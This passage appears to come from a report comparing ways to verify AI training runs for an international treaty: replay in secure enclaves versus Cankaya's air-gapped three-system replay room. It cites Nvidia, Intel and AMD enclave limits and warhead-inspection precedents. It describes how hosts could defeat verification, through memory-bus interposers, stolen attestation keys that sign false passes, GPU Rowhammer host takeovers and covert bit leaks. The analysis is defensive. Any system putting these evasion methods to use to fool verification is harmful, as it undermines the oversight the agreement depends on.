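Intel and AMD had excluded these attacks from their threat models before anyone carried them out. Intel cites its 2021 paper on SGX for large servers, which put attacks of this type outside the encryption's protection. It didn't issue a CVE (the standard public identifier for a security flaw) for WireTap or Battering RAM, and TEE.fail didn't change its position. AMD plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Red Hot Cyber reports that Arm gave a similar answer when researchers warned that Battering RAM might apply to the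 enclave system in its processor designs.

Nvidia's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that confidential mode should withstand "basic" physical attacks but need not withstand "sophisticated" ones, and they don't define the line between the two. But their goals include ensuring that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory buses "cannot leak data or code", and an interposer that hobbyists can build for under $1,000 seems closer to basic. Nvidia's own encryption serves this goal on the PCIe bus. For the VM's memory, Nvidia relies on the CPU makers, who have never promised to stop an interposer there.

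Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves should protect against. The companies can reply that their exclusions were public. Most cloud customers can tolerate the exclusions because a large cloud company has a reputation to lose and controls who enters its buildings. The parties to a replay can't assume either about each other.

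The replies have brought only partial fixes:

- **Integrity checking.** Fifth-generation Xeons and some Xeon 6 processors have a mode that adds integrity protection to memory. Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory accesses. It doesn't claim that the mode stops a device that only reads, as in TEE.fail.
- **Microcode.** Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption of current processors through an update to their microcode, the built-in instructions that run the chip.
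- **Lists of known machines.** Intel suggests that owners prove which machines they control by identifying their certificates. Several blockchain services have started to check that a processor is in a trusted data centre, or to accept only listed processors.

No manufacturer appears to have replaced the deterministic encryption as of December 2026. Nvidia's Vera CPU uses Arm's architecture, and nobody seems to have published a test of its memory encryption against an interposer.

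### What a hostile host could do with a replay

An inspector that hosts the replay would try to steal the checkpoint key. It could extract the signing key from one of its own servers weeks before the developer sent anything, then set up a fake enclave on an ordinary computer. As in a relay attack, the developer would see valid reports and send the checkpoint key, which would expose the whole checkpoint to the inspector. The inspector could then hide the theft by running an honest replay.

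Reading the weights directly from the VM's memory would be much harder. Deterministic encryption leaks information through repeated 16-byte blocks, which are rare in weights because weights are long lists of varied numbers. Short secrets that the program uses repeatedly are at greater risk.

A developer that hosts the replay already has the weights and would want a false pass. With a stolen key, it could sign a report containing all the right hashes and the word "passed" without opening any of the files. The inspector would then catch nothing by random sampling, however many segments it drew. Forging the reports would take far less compute than running the replays.

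Checking reports against a list of the processors' identity numbers would catch a report signed with a key from another machine, but not one signed with a key from a listed processor, and the listed processors are in the developer's building.

A third-party host could do either, or sell the access. Even if the organisation running the site were honest, one employee might not be, as in the KU Leuven team's example of maintenance staff. Both governments would have reason to recruit such an employee.

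On current hardware, a developer that lets a rival government host the replay without posting its own guards on site gets little protection from the enclave and has to trust that government.

### What guards, cameras and sealed rooms would restore

Intel and AMD designed their protection for data centres where someone keeps attackers away from the hardware. Guards from both sides would recreate those conditions by watching the machines continuously. Neither side could then fit an interposer, and the enclave would have to resist only software attacks, which it does much better.

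The parties have to start guarding the machine well before the replay, because a key extracted months earlier is still valid and a machine whose key was stolen may look and behave like any other. They could buy new processors from several dealers, open the boxes together and choose at random which ones to install. They could also examine the memory modules before closing the case, since an interposer may go unnoticed in normal operation.

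Cameras can record anyone opening a server, but they can't show what was inside a part before it arrived. Someone from each side also has to watch the footage live or check it later. A gap of a few minutes in coverage could matter, because neither side could rule out an attack that leaves no trace. Tamper-evident seals help cover such gaps if each side brings its own and the other can't copy them.

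A sealed room without outside connections would also make it harder for a host to borrow reports from a GPU in another building, because the host would need some way to send that GPU each fresh request. If the developer's representative stands beside the server and checks its reports over a cable, a distant computer can't take the server's place, and the representative can enter the checkpoint key on the spot. Someone would still have to make sure that the room contained no hidden transmitter or second computer.

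Physical security doesn't reveal faults in the checking program or in secret training code, and it doesn't protect against a dishonest manufacturer. Guards can also be bribed. In a jointly guarded building, the enclave would no longer have to withstand the host's attacks by itself, and would mainly limit what the guards and technicians could steal.

Keeping two people from each side in one room on every shift would take 20 staff, because covering nights, weekends and leave requires five shifts. That is affordable for a treaty with a few replay sites, but it would be less practical if every developer hosted its own.

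### Flipping bits in GPU memory

A separate group of attacks needs no physical access. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that it disturbs the electric charge in neighbouring rows and changes bits there, even if the attacker has no permission to write to those rows. Researchers had known of the problem in ordinary computer memory for over a decade before *GPUHammer* (2025) first demonstrated it on an Nvidia graphics card.

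That work caused eight bit flips in an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and used flips of this kind to make AI models less accurate. Later attacks on the same card caused more:

| Attack | Bit flips per GB on an RTX A6000 |
|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| *GPUBreach* | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| *GPUThor* | 114,488 |

The figures come from *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). Its headline claim of up to 500 times more flips than GDDRHammer is based on a comparison between different cards, using the GPUThor result on an A5000. On the A6000, the increase is about 150 times.

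With more flips, an attacker can take over the host computer. *GPUBreach* (2026) used flips in the tables that control access to GPU memory to let an ordinary program read and change any data on the card. The program then exploited bugs in Nvidia's driver to take control of the host. GeForge and GDDRHammer led to similar takeovers, but only with the IOMMU switched off. The IOMMU is a hardware safeguard that limits which parts of the computer's memory a device can reach.

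Nvidia recommended error correction against Rowhammer. It can repair one wrong bit in a small group and detect two, but three can go undetected. Lin and colleagues found 387 double flips and two triple flips across four types of card. With error correction on, they made an A6000 fail about once an hour and gained full control of the host. Nvidia issued a new security notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

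None of these attacks has reached the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that data-centre GPUs such as the H100 and B200 use. *GPUHammer* found no bit flips on an A100, an older data-centre GPU with HBM, and Lin and colleagues found none on the HBM cards they tried. *GPUBreach* notes that Nvidia's 2025 notice lists Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that Rowhammer may affect, but the notice doesn't demonstrate an attack on them.

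The negative results are reassuring but not conclusive. On the A6000, the number of bit flips rose about 7,000-fold in just over a year, as researchers learned how the memory's defences worked. Newer HBM corrects errors inside the memory chip, which hides single flips from an attacker. Lin and colleagues expect that several flips at once could still defeat this correction.

If someone finds a way to flip bits in HBM, the main threat would be the developer. A replay VM has its GPUs to itself, so no other customer's program can hammer their memory, but the developer's secret training code runs on them and the inspector can't read it. If that code took over the GPU, it might then attack the driver in the VM and reach the checking program. The enclave would then sign a false verdict, and its attestation report would still be genuine. *GPUBreach* lists the effect of confidential mode on its attack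 as unknown, but one feature the attack needs, automatic movement of data between CPU and GPU memory, does work in that mode.

The parties could limit the damage by making the comparison in a second VM that never runs the developer's code. The first VM would have to hand over the complete weights, because a hash is short enough for the developer to hide in the training code. This would help most when the inspector hosts the machines, because a developer that hosted them could wait until its code controlled the first VM, then feed it the finished checkpoint to pass on as the result.

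## Air-gapped replay on several machines instead of one enclave

In an enclave replay, both parties have to trust the same chips. Naci Cankaya, who imitated GPU rounding on a CPU, thinks researchers should largely stop trying to make chips that two rival states could both trust. Cankaya's June 2026 working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, proposes running the same replay on several computers in a sealed room. Each party would trust at least one of the computers, and a result would leave the room only if all of them produced it.

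Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which a government and all its companies cheat together while the inspecting government and its companies try to steal their secrets. The developer hosts the room, and its confidential files never leave the site, even in encrypted form. Nobody has built the system, but Cankaya's goal is equipment that data centres can add to their existing machines within weeks or months, for less than 10% of what those machines cost and ideally less than 1%.

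### The argument against a shared chip

A government that relies on a foreign chip has to be sure that nobody tampered with its design or manufacture, and Cankaya argues that inspection can't establish this. Researchers have shown that an attacker can hide faults in a chip by changing only the dopants, the impurities that control how its transistors conduct. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout looking normal, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change.

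An uncompromised main processor wouldn't be enough, because a device that reads data from an optical fibre also needs a complex signal processor to turn light into bits. Securing the supply of such processors takes a national security agency years and expensive facilities, even when only its own government has to trust them.

Cankaya would therefore treat every processor as untrusted unless the party relying on it had made and assembled it at home. The same reasoning counts against enclaves, because rival states are unlikely to believe that commercial chip makers could resist their own or foreign governments. The only components both parties would need to trust are ones without logic, such as glass fibres, which they can examine under a microscope.

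### Thirty years of warhead inspection

Cankaya's main precedent comes from nuclear arms control. A warhead's radiation can show an inspector that the warhead is genuine, but it also reveals secrets of the design. Since the early 1990s, researchers have proposed information barriers, devices that measure the radiation and display only a pass or a fail. The warhead's owner needs to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector that the owner hasn't rigged it. A developer and an inspector need the same two assurances from a replay.

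Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States began work on one of the earliest, CIVET, in the late 1980s. It checked whether an object had agreed properties. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, report that CIVET ran custom software on a simple processor, without a general-purpose operating system. According to Cankaya, both sides could inspect all of its hardware and software.

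TRIS, from Sandia National Laboratories, instead compares a warhead's radiation with a template recorded from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The comparison needs only 16 numbers (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020, *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*). TRIS contains two computers, a "red" one that handles the secret measurements and a "black" one that displays the result. The latest version keeps this split, and its black side passes on only harmless messages (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024, *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*).

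Even such a simple device had weak points. Weber, Strother and colleagues report in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* that the part of the first TRIS that sorted radiation by energy was outside the protected case. One chip inside the case held data that software checks couldn't authenticate.

Kütt and Glaser conclude that almost thirty years of research have produced no viable and widely accepted information barrier, because the two sides can't both trust the electronics. They built a prototype around an Apple IIe, a home computer whose 6502 processor has only about 4,200 transistors and dates from the 1970s, when nobody would have thought to plant a backdoor for warhead inspections. The prototype detected subtle differences between radiation sources in two to three minutes. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues avoided electronics altogether by using detectors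 that respond to neutrons physically (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, 2016).

Neither approach could perform a replay. The state needed to resume training a trillion-parameter model is about three trillion numbers, compared with 16 for TRIS. A single training step on a dense model of that size takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which would take a 6502 running at a million cycles per second at least 190,000 years.

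This history supports Cankaya's argument, since a GPU is much more complicated than any device the arms-control researchers failed to agree on. But no treaty has yet required inspectors to authenticate warheads this way, so some of the failure may reflect a lack of demand. Replay also avoids a problem with TRIS, whose radiation templates are secret and have to be stored safely. An inspector can keep the hash of a checkpoint without learning anything about the weights.

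### Inside the replay room

The room needs a trustworthy record to check against. Cankaya would put network taps on the developer's links to the outside world and send the inspector only hashes of the traffic. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya and four others propose having processors from both sides compute these hashes, so that neither side can falsify them. The developer keeps the data behind the hashes. A replay would then work roughly like this:

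1. The inspector chooses a segment and sends the request into the room through a one-way link. The sending end has only a laser and the receiving end has only a light detector, so the room can't send anything back along that fibre. The developer monitors the fibre to make sure.
2. The developer supplies the checkpoint, batches, code and settings. Optical splitters, which are glass fibres fused so that light entering one leaves through several, send identical copies to every computing system in the room.
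3. There are at least three of these systems. The developer trusts one, the inspector trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. They come from different supply chains and run different software. Each one checks the files against the recorded hashes.
4. In each system, a small checking device gives the heavy work to a fast accelerator, such as a GPU, that its owner doesn't have to trust. The device passes on the starting checkpoint and the other inputs but withholds the final checkpoint. The accelerator can't fake a match because it doesn't know what result the developer claimed.
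5. The checking device compares the accelerator's result with the developer's claim. This is a simple task, so the device can be simple enough for engineers to prove its design correct.
6. The three systems compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree.
7. The verdict leaves through a gateway that the developer controls. The gateway turns the light into an electrical signal and back again, which removes anything hidden in the light itself, and it varies the timing so that delays carry no information. Splitters show both parties the outgoing message, and the inspector's equipment checks that the gateway hasn't altered it.

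If the developer can't produce a file that matches its hash, it fails the check outright. If the replay gives a different result or the systems' results differ from each other, the parties investigate.

A disagreement can leak information, because the inspector's system can read the weights and could deliberately give a wrong verdict to signal the answer to a yes-or-no question about them. Each such fault reveals one bit, and Cankaya thinks even a few bits could matter. The parties would therefore agree on a maximum number of faults, and exceeding that limit would lead to an investigation.

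Keeping the answer from the accelerator is harder in a training replay, because the final checkpoint of one segment is the starting checkpoint of the next. An accelerator that replayed segment 41 and then segment 40 would already hold the answer for segment 40. Replaying segments in order or wiping the accelerator's memory between them could prevent this. Cankaya describes a way to check a wipe by filling the memory with random data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces of it. That would take tens of minutes for the memory of a group of servers, and hours for their disks.

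Cankaya cites a precedent, TrustGuard, a research design in which a small trusted chip rechecks a powerful processor's calculations before any output leaves the computer. The TrustGuard prototype took only 3,543 lines of hardware code.

Cankaya's design still depends on physical security. It assumes cameras, sensors and possibly guards from varied backgrounds, and random inspections of the splitters and one-way links. The inspector's system holds the developer's weights, so it could send them out if the parties can't protect the room.

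### What training adds

Most of Cankaya's worked example concerns inference, where a tap can record the text going in and out of a small group of servers. Monitoring training would require either treating the whole training cluster as one sealed unit or tapping the much faster links that carry gradients and checkpoints. Those links carry so much data that the taps would probably have to sample the traffic at random.

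In the comments under the online version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya defends bit-exact replay for inference but says verifying training is a different problem. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. Relying on these audits is a serious limitation for an agreement that restricts training, because an audit of a finished model may not reveal how the developer made it.

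Speed also conflicts with independence. If all three accelerators are the same type of GPU as in the original run, they can reproduce its results at full speed, but they share a manufacturer. Withholding the answer wouldn't fully protect the inspector from a backdoor in that GPU, because the developer supplies the code and data and could hide instructions for the backdoor in them. All three systems might then produce the same false result. Accelerators from unrelated manufacturers would remove this risk, but they would have to imitate the original GPU's rounding, which takes at least ten times as much computation.

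Three systems also can't stop the developer from hiding extra training data in its secret code, since each would run the same code.

Cankaya would replace the room with zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical. These cryptographic proofs show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs, so the inspector's machines would never handle the developer's data. In the best demonstration Cankaya cites, one A100 took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens. The GPU would normally finish that pass in under a second. The demonstration covered only inference, and a training step also includes the backward pass and the weight update.

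### The case for enclaves

The main argument for enclaves is that customers can already buy them. They run on the GPUs that many developers train on, and a replay would mostly need new software.

The replay room needs more equipment that doesn't exist yet. Splitters and one-way links are ordinary products, but Cankaya expects the checking devices may need custom circuits. Nobody has built the hardwired filter that Cankaya wants on the network links to remove hidden messages. *If you can't trust then verify*, a simplified account of the idea, notes at Cankaya's request that the scheme is a proposal and that many pieces need extensive work. Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic about schemes of this general type. They think verifying rules on data-centre AI is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

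James Petrie and Onni Aarne considered similar choices in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 report for ARIA, a British government research agency. They propose adding a small open-source processor to AI chips to check compliance with agreed rules, inside an enclosure that reveals tampering. Like Cankaya's checking devices, this processor could be designed so that nobody has to trust the AI chip. Unlike with Cankaya's devices, all parties would trust the same processor. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a state that helped design it could plant subtle weaknesses.

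They list trusted execution environments as the first of seven technical options. Others include repurposing the GPU's security processor, replacing the network card and adding a separate chip. They also compare four ways of changing AI hardware:

| Change | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware built into the chip or board | Best security and access to data | 3.7 to 7.9 years before it displaces older chips in leading AI development |
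| Hardware added to existing chips | Faster, with less need for the manufacturer's help | Easier for an attacker to separate from the chip |
| New firmware | Among the fastest to deploy | Relies on the chip's existing security, which is limited |
| New software | Among the fastest to deploy | The same, and easier to alter than firmware |

A replay in today's enclaves belongs in the last row because the chips already have the necessary hardware. By Petrie and Aarne's reasoning, it would be quick to deploy but only as secure as those chips. They also point out that stealing data may require breaking only one device, whereas evading limits on chip use could require modifying thousands. A single server replaying a late segment of training holds nearly finished weights, so it is the kind of device an attacker would choose.

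### Comparing the two

| | One enclave | Replay room with three systems |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | A host that breaks the CPU's protection can obtain the checkpoint key | The inspector's system reads everything, but the room controls what leaves |
| Integrity | A stolen CPU key can sign a false pass | A false pass requires the same wrong answer from all three systems |
| Computation to replay 3% of a run | About 3.4% to 3.7% of the run, on one Blackwell server | About 9% with the original type of GPU; at least 90% if all three systems imitate its rounding |
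| Readiness | On sale, but nobody has demonstrated a full training replay | A design on paper |
| Scale | About 91 billion parameters on a Blackwell server; about 1.3 trillion on a Vera Rubin rack, if Nvidia's claims hold | The same limits for each system, with three times the hardware |

The replay room's clearest advantage over an enclave is in integrity. An inspector with its own system in the room can rely on that system for the final comparison instead of having to trust an enclave's signature.

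The replay room protects the developer's secrets better than an enclave hosted by the inspector, but not as well as one hosted by the developer. Both the room and the developer-hosted enclave keep the machines on the developer's site, but the room also requires bringing the inspector's computers near the weights. A developer worried only about secrecy would therefore prefer to host an enclave, but after TEE.fail an inspector would probably object.

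Cost depends on the sample and on how many systems repeat it:

cost = share of the run replayed × number of systems × slowdown

With the original type of GPU, this gives 3% × 3 × 1 = 9%, just within Cankaya's upper limit of 10% if computation is a fair guide to hardware cost. With imitated rounding, it gives 3% × 3 × 10 = 90%. Shorter segments would help, because the inspector needs about 300 draws regardless of segment length. If the developer divided the run into 100,000 segments instead of 10,000, those draws would cover 0.3% of it, and the total with imitated rounding would fall to 9%. But the developer would have to keep ten times as many checkpoints, which would take up 1.2 million TB for a trillion-parameter model at 12 TB per checkpoint.

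Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate an extra cost of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with support from the top. By that standard, developers would accept the cost of an enclave under a domestic regulation, but would accept the cost of three systems only if a government badly wanted the agreement.

Replaying training also requires a much larger room. Cankaya suggests that the room might hold as few as three server racks, which seems plausible for checking samples of inference. But replaying 1% of a training run that used 100,000 GPUs, in the same number of weeks as the original, takes 1,000 GPUs. With 72 GPUs to a rack, each system would need 14 racks, and the three systems together would need 42. The parties would have to guard and inspect all of them.

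### An enclave inside the guarded room

The parties could also combine the designs by putting one GPU server in confidential mode inside a guarded, air-gapped room on the developer's site. Each party would place its own small checking device beside the server. The devices would check the input files, the attestation reports and the result, and a verdict would leave the room only if the devices agreed. This would need about a third as much computation as three full systems, though nobody appears to have published a detailed design. It also fits Scher and Thiergart's view that physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready.

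The developer would gain a second layer of secrecy. An inspector that hosts an enclave already has the encrypted checkpoint and needs to steal only a 32-byte key. In the shared room, the encrypted checkpoint stays on the developer's site, so a thief would have to take out both the checkpoint and the key. The guards would have to search everyone who left, because the 12 TB checkpoint fits on a single large disk.

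The inspector would no longer have to rely on the attestation report alone. Its own guards would make it harder for the developer to install an interposer, and its checking device would compare the output with the committed hash. The developer could still try to store the expected checkpoint on the server beforehand and have altered software return it. Wiping the server before each replay would make that much harder, and the attestation report should expose the altered software.

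The combination would still rely on a single GPU manufacturer, which matters most to a Chinese inspector checking an American developer. A second system with independent chips could recheck a small part of the work. If the enclave replayed 3% of a run and the second system repeated a tenth of those segments at ten times the computation, the total would be about

3% × 1.13 + 0.3% × 10 ≈ 6.4%

If a backdoor altered the results of ten replayed segments, the second system would have about a 65% chance of rechecking at least one of them. That might deter a manufacturer, which would lose customers everywhere if anyone exposed the backdoor.

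The two layers aren't fully independent, because a corrupt guard who could install an interposer might also be able to smuggle out the data it recorded. Confidential mode could still cause false alarms by changing the kernels.

They would also have to decide how many rooms to build. A room at each developer's site would keep even encrypted files on site, but Cankaya warns that each additional room is another place secrets could leak. At 20 guards per room, ten sites would need 200 guards. A single shared room would need only 20, but developers would have to send it their encrypted checkpoints, and anyone with copies of those files could again decrypt them with a stolen key.
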